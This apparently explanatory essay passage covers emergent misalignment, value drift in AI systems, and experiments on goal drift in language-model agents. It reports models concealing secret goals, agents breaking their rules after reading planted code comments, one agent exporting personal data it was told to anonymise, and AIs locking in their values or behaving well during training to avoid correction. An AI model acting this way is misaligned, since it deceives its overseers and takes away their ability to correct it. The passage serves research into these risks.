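An AI that maximized −V would always choose the action that made the world worst by human values. Betley and colleagues instead describe harmful behavior that is diffuse and not directed at any goal. Their model gave acceptable answers most of the time, and which answers were bad depended partly on chance. It also usually refused requests for help with crimes, although helping would have been an easy way for a maximizer of −V to do damage.

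The bad answers were also poor strategy, since a hostile AI that could still be shut down would do best to seem friendly. In *On Emergent Misalignment*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes the behavior as stereotypical evil, with the model giving whatever answer would sound most evil at that moment.

This makes sense if the model is imitating villains from stories and websites. Villains usually want power, money, revenge or admiration, as ordinary people do, and few would fill the universe with suffering for its own sake. A villain who took over the world would probably act more like a human tyrant than like an agent with the goal −V. That could still be worse than extinction, since a tyrant can keep people alive to punish them.

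A model can also imitate an indifferent AI. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a private thought in which it reminded itself not to reveal its secret goal, and Claude completed the thought with "making paperclips". Nothing in its training would have rewarded a love of paperclips, so they think Claude borrowed the goal from familiar stories about AI. A model that talks about a hostile or indifferent goal may therefore only be playing a character that fits the text.

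But a model playing a part can do real damage if it can act. The original experiments judged short answers to questions, and Betley and colleagues caution that these may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice. Models now carry out long tasks on their own. To imitate a patient, intelligent villain over weeks of work, a model would have to make plans and hide them, and its behavior would then be directed at a goal after all. None of the tests described here used tasks that long, so they show that narrow training can produce hostile behavior but give little evidence about whether it could produce a lasting hostile goal.

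### Do language models violate the separation principle?

Yudkowsky's separation principle would keep early AI systems from learning the whole of human values. But a model trained on much of what people have written learns in detail what they love and fear. *Story Imprinting* (2026) notes that developers also increasingly try to shape the Assistant's character and values, not only its skills.

On a strict reading, language models violate the principle, because what they know about good outcomes also identifies the bad ones. Emergent misalignment shows that a small amount of training can lead a model to use this knowledge. This can happen in commercial products too, since companies often fine-tune models for special purposes.

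Nadaf's method finds the persona subspace by subtracting the model's representation of a cautious speaker from that of a reckless one, so the same directions identify both bad and good character. Moving a model one way along them makes it worse, and moving it the other way would presumably make it better. This is the closest thing to a minus sign that anyone has found in a language model, but unlike the sign in front of V, it comes in degrees. Li and colleagues' results also suggest that no single direction works for every kind of training.

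Yudkowsky's example was an AI that contained an exact description of V and was built to maximize it. Language models contain no such description, but a looser reading of the principle concerns only what an AI is trying to achieve. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the "goodness" a model has learned matches actual goodness. It might, for example, give too much weight to social consensus and too little to uncomfortable truths. They also doubt that the concept drives the model, because a little tuning can make it profess either virtue or vice.

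If they are right, reversing a model's idea of goodness would not produce −V. The outcome would probably be less bad than the worst possible one, as with the reversed AI that had only a rough idea of welfare. But a model could still cause agony without an accurate representation of all human values. Pain is one of the simpler parts of V, and people have written about it at great length, so a model could represent torture accurately even if it were quite wrong about what makes a life meaningful.

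Yudkowsky and Soares see a little good news in the experiments. If bad behaviors are linked, good ones probably are too, so teaching a model to behave well in one area may improve its behavior in others. They think that this could make fairly weak AIs more useful than they had expected, but that it matters little for superintelligence.

Developers could try to restore some separation by choosing a model's training text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on different collections of text. They gave each model a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of situations, such as deciding whether to make its successor loyal to its own goals.

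| Text the model learned from | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% |
| Ordinary text, with extra stories of misaligned AIs | 51% |
| Ordinary text, with most discussion of AI removed | 31% |
| Ordinary text, with extra stories of aligned AIs | 9% |

Removing text from the training data helped, but adding documents about aligned AIs helped much more. The added documents made up only about 1 percent of the training data, and most of the benefit remained after further training of the kind companies use. The documents explain why the AI rejected the misaligned option, so they describe both good and bad behavior. A developer who wants a well-behaved model therefore has a practical reason to teach it more about both, which is the opposite of what the separation principle recommends.

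The filter also left descriptions of human cruelty in place, since it removed only text about AI and menacing non-human minds. *Story Imprinting* reports that assistants absorb traits from human characters in stories who resemble them, so human villains can influence them too. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) warns that the Assistant can become a patchwork of many people's traits and inherit values nobody intended. Removing every description of cruelty and pain would take out much of history, medicine and literature, and would leave a model unable to recognize when it was hurting someone.

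One result from Tice and colleagues suggests that this knowledge can even be useful. After the usual later training, the model whose initial training data included extra stories of misaligned AIs made fewer misaligned choices than the one that started with only ordinary text. They suggest that bad behavior may be easier to train away when a model has already learned to represent it clearly.

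## An AI whose values start nearly right and then drift

Fine-tuning can change a language model's behavior abruptly, but an AI's goals might also change gradually as it learns from experience, rewrites its own instructions or helps train its successors. *Value drift* is change in an agent's goals over time that nobody chose. Developers could therefore get an AI's values right, or almost right, and still face a near miss years later.

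### Three starting points

Suppose an AI starts with human values and ends up maximizing paperclips. If its goal changes gradually, it must at some point have a near-miss goal, one only slightly different from human values, and later a moderately different one.

Many of the goals near V are harmless. For example, the goal N + *b*W is V when *b* is 10. If *b* drifts down to 5 or 1, the AI still builds a billion minds at +1, because happier minds still score higher. Suppose, as before, that protecting minds from chronic anxiety takes 1 percent of their resources, and that their welfare drops from +1 to −0.5 without it. The AI skips the protection only when *b* is below about 0.007, less than a thousandth of its starting value. The drift does no damage until *b* crosses that threshold, which may take a long time, and then the value of the future drops from +11 billion to about −4 billion. If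 *b* falls below zero, the AI's goal favors making its minds suffer.

Drifting all the way to −V is much less likely. If goals are pictured as arrows, the correlation between the AI's arrow and V's starts near +1 and would be −1 at −V. A gradual change has to pass through zero, where the AI's goal is unrelated to V, and from there random drift has no tendency to continue toward −V. If goals have 1,000 independent features, a goal picked at random usually has a correlation with V within a few hundredths of zero, and a correlation as low as −0.5 practically never occurs. Random drift therefore tends to leave the AI with a goal unrelated to V. Reversing the goal takes an abrupt design change, such as the flipped sign that Yudkowsky describes as a "short path" to a fate worse than death. Changing that one symbol takes the AI's goal from V to −V without passing through the goals in between.

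A goal can be unrelated to V in this sense and still be terrible. The goal 10N − W is at right angles to N + 10W, because 1 × 10 + 10 × (−1) = 0. An AI with this goal gains 11 points for a mind in agony and 9 for a happy one, so it fills its space with minds in agony. The goal W − 10N is also unrelated to V, but an AI with that goal loses at least 9 points for every mind, so it makes none. Slow drift could therefore produce a hostile goal if the AI kept wanting minds to exist while its concern for their welfare turned negative.

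An AI that starts as a near miss already has goals close to human values, and drift may move them further away. Most random changes lead toward goals that have nothing to do with people. Drift would therefore probably improve the future produced by the near miss N + 10W′, which was worth −4 billion, since a universe of paperclips is worth about zero. It is unlikely to correct the mistake in W′, because very few of the possible changes would do that. Drift would also tend to worsen a near miss that had turned out fairly well, such as the one with minds at +0.3.

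A paperclip maximizer might drift toward making staples. To become a near miss, it would have to acquire by chance an interest in minds and in something like their welfare, which is about as unlikely as a random goal starting with these features. More realistically, something would push its goals in one direction, as when developers retrain an indifferent AI to care about people. Such deliberate retraining, which isn't drift, moves the AI along Tomasik's near-miss curve from the left.

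### A model with two weights

A toy model can show how the chance of a dangerous passage depends on the starting point. It illustrates the reasoning and is not an estimate for any real AI. Let the AI's goal be

*a*N + *b*W,

where *a* is the weight it puts on minds existing and *b* the weight on their welfare. Both start above zero. Each then changes in small random steps, up or down with equal probability, and the two weights drift independently and equally fast. If *b* reaches zero first, the AI makes minds without caring how they fare.

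Picture the two weights as a point on a graph, with *a* across and *b* up. The point starts in the upper right quarter and wanders until it hits one of the edges. It has no preferred direction, so the chance of hitting the bottom edge first, where *b* is zero, must equal the average of that chance over the points around it. The chance is 1 on the bottom edge and 0 on the left edge. The only solution falls evenly with the angle of the line from the origin to the starting point:

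chance that *b* reaches zero first = 1 − (2/π) × arctan(*b*/*a*).

| Starting weights | *b* reaches zero before *a* does | *a* is positive when *b* first reaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| *b* = *a* | 50% | 75% |
| *b* = 2*a* | 30% | 65% |
| *b* = 10*a*, as in V | 6% | 53% |

The last column is there because nothing terrible happens when *a* reaches zero. The AI no longer values minds for their own sake, but it still makes happy ones because it values their welfare. If the drift continues, *b* eventually reaches zero too, and *a* may be positive again by then. A large starting weight on welfare therefore mostly delays this. With *b* = 10 and steps of 0.1, half of all such walks take more than 22,000 steps to bring *b* to zero.

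Minds that the AI doesn't care about aren't necessarily miserable. If their average welfare is *w*, a billion of them are worth (1 + 10*w*) billion under V, which is negative only when *w* is below −0.1. But a random walk that reaches zero soon crosses it, and once *b* is negative, the AI prefers agony.

The weights might drift together. An AI's interest in minds and its interest in their welfare could both rest on one underlying concern for people, so that whatever weakens one weakens the other. When *b* starts twice as large as *a*, it has a 30 percent chance of reaching zero first if their steps are independent. That chance falls to 25 percent with a correlation of 0.5 and 19 percent with a correlation of 0.8. It is zero with perfect correlation, because the gap between the weights never changes, and rises to a third if the steps are perfectly opposed. When the weights start out equal,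 the chance is 50 percent whatever the correlation.

A pull back toward the starting point changes much more. Suppose *b* starts at 1 and moves by about 0.01 per step. Without a pull, it has a 32 percent chance of reaching zero within 10,000 steps. If each step also undoes 1 percent of the distance drifted, *b* usually stays within about 0.07 of its starting point and practically never reaches zero. If each step undoes only 0.01 percent, the typical distance rises to 0.7, and a long enough run will reach zero. A pull isn't always good, because it would hold a miserable near miss in place as firmly as it would hold an aligned AI.

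The result also depends on how each step changes the weights. If each step changed a weight by a percentage of its current value, neither weight would ever reach zero.

The model leaves out everything an AI might make instead of minds. We can add 1,000 other products, each needing as many resources as a mind, with weights that start at zero and drift as fast as *a* and *b*. By the time a typical weight has moved by 3.5, the highest-scoring product is worth about 11 points, as much as a happy mind was worth under V. The chance that *b* has fallen from 10 to zero by then is about 0.4 percent. On these assumptions, a drifting AI usually turns into something like a paperclip maximizer before it stops caring about welfare. An AI with goals drawn mainly from human writing might have fewer alternatives unconnected with minds, which would raise its chance of becoming a near miss.

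### Drift in human values

Human values drift too. In his essay on near misses on the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik suggests crudely modeling a near-miss AI's values as human values plus random noise. He then asks why the same noise in future generations of people should be less worrying.

He answers that human brains are biologically similar, and that basic instincts will probably prevent the very worst kinds of drift. It is hard to imagine most people wanting, any time soon, to create as much suffering as physics allows. In the two-weight model, shared biology pulls values back toward the start, because children are born with much the same instincts however far their parents' values have moved. An AI that lacks a robust sense of what people mean has no such protection. It would surely come to understand what its developers intended, but it might not care.

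The objection is that biology pulls people back toward values that include a good deal of cruelty. Tomasik asks what would happen if the religious belief in eternal torment became more popular among the world's elites. He also recalls progressives in internet comments in 2017 and 2018 who enjoyed the personal misfortunes of Trump administration members, and admits that he occasionally feels such pleasure himself. Macé and colleagues add that a desire to greatly harm members of other groups seems to have played a large part in genocides and war crimes.

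Shared biology therefore makes humans very unlikely to adopt −V as a goal, but it doesn't rule out that powerful people could keep their enemies alive to punish them. This protection would also weaken if people learned to redesign their instincts. Tomasik still finds it plausible that human values will improve over the next few decades, as education spreads and traditional religious belief declines.

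Values can also change as one person passes them to another. In one of Tomasik's examples, Anthony wants people to protect animals and the environment, and he persuades Briana to care about animals. Briana notices how much misery there is in the wild, concludes that the best remedy is less wilderness, and campaigns to shrink animal habitats. Anthony would have preferred that she take up something unrelated, such as stamp collecting. Although nobody's instincts failed, Briana reasoned from a value she had learned from Anthony to a conclusion he hated, and an AI could do the same.

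### Measurements in language models

Since 2025, researchers have tested how well language models keep to a goal over long tasks. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put models in charge of a simulated investment fund and told them either to maximize profits or to minimize carbon emissions. The models then received emails and news stories that pressured them to pursue the other goal, but no order to switch. The researchers scored drift from 0 to 1 by comparing each model's purchases with those it made without this pressure.

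All four models drifted from their goals. When the prompt only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to pursue profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to cut emissions. A more forceful prompt greatly reduced the drift, and the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

Some of the tests looked for early signs of *intrinsification*, which *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes as a means becoming an end. A person might start earning money to support a family and come to want it for its own sake. Arike and colleagues told models to pursue a temporary goal as a step toward their original one, then return to the original. The longer the temporary phase lasted, the more the models drifted. But models also copied patterns more as their transcripts grew, so an agent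 that has bought oil stocks 30 times may buy them again by repeating the pattern, without having come to value profit.

Newer models do much better on this test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found practically no drift over 30 steps in any model except the old GPT-4o-mini. They also had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the assigned goal. After a long temporary phase, most of the models that took over identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but failed to sell the old holdings. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently in all these settings. A model that doesn't drift by itself can therefore inherit drift from a weaker one, which matters if AIs pass long projects to each other.

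In one of their experiments, the researchers had models maximize profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the models' instructions to make lowering emissions the goal. GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, although Claude usually switched when it could reason before acting. Models almost always followed one goal completely rather than mixing the two. This fits the idea that reversals happen in jumps, but the researchers caused this jump by changing the instructions.

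Drift in these systems seems to favor some values over others. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents a rule that favored one value over another, then planted arguments against the rule in code comments. In one test, GPT-5 mini had a rule to skip repeated security checks to save time. The model obeyed at first, but by the ninth of 12 requests it broke the rule in every run. When the rule favored security and the comments favored speed, it hardly drifted. Claude Haiku 4.5 also drifted more readily under pressure toward privacy or security.

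These agents disobeyed by being more careful than their instructions allowed, so the values they learned in training seem to have pulled them away from those instructions. That is reassuring only if the values are good. In one test, Grok Code Fast 1 drifted the other way and exported personal data it had been told to make anonymous. Saebo and colleagues also warn that anyone able to edit the code could use an agent's good values against its owner, for example by inventing a security problem.

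Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, looked for a pull directly. At each turn of a conversation, they measured how far a model's word probabilities had moved from those of GPT-4.1, which served as a reference for staying on task. They then fitted the change from one turn to the next with

change = *c* + *k* × current distance.

If *k* is negative, the distance tends to shrink when it is large, and it settles around −*c*/*k*. The distance did settle in Dongre and colleagues' experiments, and reminding a model of the goal lowered the level where it settled, from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama-3.1-8B. But the conversations were short, and random noise alone can produce a negative *k* over so few turns. They studied models losing track of a conversation, which they distinguish from a change in values.

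Two other experiments come closer to testing values. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) assigned simulated people value profiles from the World Values Survey and let them talk to each other. By the stricter of two measures, 1.9 percent of the personas played by GPT-4o and 6.4 percent of those played by Gemma-4-E4B drifted. Drift was measured from each persona's first two conversations, so the figures exclude any gap between its assigned profile and its initial behavior. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), models repeatedly rewrote their own prompts in 54 runs. Honesty, curiosity and clarity appeared in most runs of every model from the first version on, and later versions tended to add themes such as adaptability, safety and care.

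In all of these experiments the models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stayed the same. A model with fixed weights returns to its original state in every new conversation, which strongly limits drift. Further training removes that limit. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested models before and after they trained on data they had generated themselves. Safety declined in all of them and kept falling as the training went on, roughly as one would expect if nothing corrected the drift. The decline was in safe behavior, such as refusing harmful requests, so it is only weak evidence of whether the models had moved toward a near miss or merely lost some of their earlier training.

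Traits can also pass from one model to the next. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) began with a model fine-tuned to prefer owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. Each later model trained on the previous model's output, after a filter had removed everything except digits and punctuation. Even so, the trait decayed only slowly down the line. A developer who checked the training data for a bad trait could miss one that spread this way.

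*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) argues that safety must erode in any closed society of AIs that learn only from one another, by analogy with entropy growing in an isolated system. In its logs, some agents went along with a dangerous plan after describing it as academic exploration. The analogy is too general to establish that erosion is inevitable, since the personas that talked to each other in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* mostly kept their values. But those personas had fixed weights and no dangerous tasks, so the two papers' results don't directly conflict.

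### When a passage does lasting harm

A temporary near miss may matter very little. If an AI answering questions in a data center had distorted values for a week, it could hurt some of its users, but developers could still correct it. The same week would be far worse if the AI already controlled the resources of many stars, and worse still if it decided during that week never to change its goal.

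Suppose an AI's goal drifts for 1,000 days and is a harmful near miss on 20 of them. If the AI never locks in its goal and controls little during those 20 days, the harm is small. If it gains the power to lock in its goal on a random one of those 1,000 days and does so immediately, there is a 2 percent chance that the near miss becomes permanent. The AI will then still have this goal when it controls much more, so a brief period early in its development can lead to much greater harm later.

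An AI has reason to lock in its values, because almost any change would lead its future self to do less of what it values now. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) concludes that the values of an AI that has taken over would by default be permanent. Permanence would be risky even if the values seemed right, because people may later learn that their idea of alignment was flawed. The values would have to adapt to new information while staying stable as the AI improved itself, and it isn't obvious how to achieve both.

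An AI may try to keep its values and fail. If it rewrites itself or builds a successor, its goals could mean something slightly different in the new system. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) describes another way to fail, in agents that make small errors and care less about the future than the present. If an agent discounts value by 5 percent per step, a loss 100 steps away counts for only 0.6 percent of its full size. A loss at step 100 equal to 17 percent of what the agent can gain in one step would then seem like a loss of only 0.1 percent. The loss the agent will tolerate grows exponentially with time, so it could become exponentially less aligned even though its error stays within a fixed limit at every step. An agent that gave the distant future full weight would not have this weakness.

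How a model is trained could affect when its values lock in. Macé and colleagues think early motives could become fixed as a final goal. If they do, a model that already understands how training works may behave well so that the goal survives until its release. Any motives it had when the goal became fixed could then last, even a distorted concern for people that further training would have corrected.

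Steadier goals have a drawback. Menon and colleagues point out that an agent's tendency to drift currently limits how long it can keep up a deception. An agent that never drifts could pursue a hidden goal for much longer and might also resist correction.

In October 2026, Højmark and Newman of the safety organization Apollo Research reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that the language model sometimes reasons about how training will change it. They noticed this while reading transcripts of ordinary tests. GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that developers might train future models on its present actions, so misbehaving now could make misbehavior more likely later. Its reasoning also touched on what kind of agent it wanted to be. Nobody had asked it to think about this, and the tests didn't mention training or future models.

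The model appeared to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. If it was right about what they wanted, this reasoning would work against drift. But a model with a near-miss goal could reason the same way and behave well in training so that nobody corrected it. Højmark and Newman think the habit most likely came from reinforcement learning, in which the model learned to reason at length about how to earn reward. They urge developers to disclose such reasoning when they find it, and want researchers to look for it throughout training. A test of the finished model could come too late, after it had settled on a goal and started to protect it.
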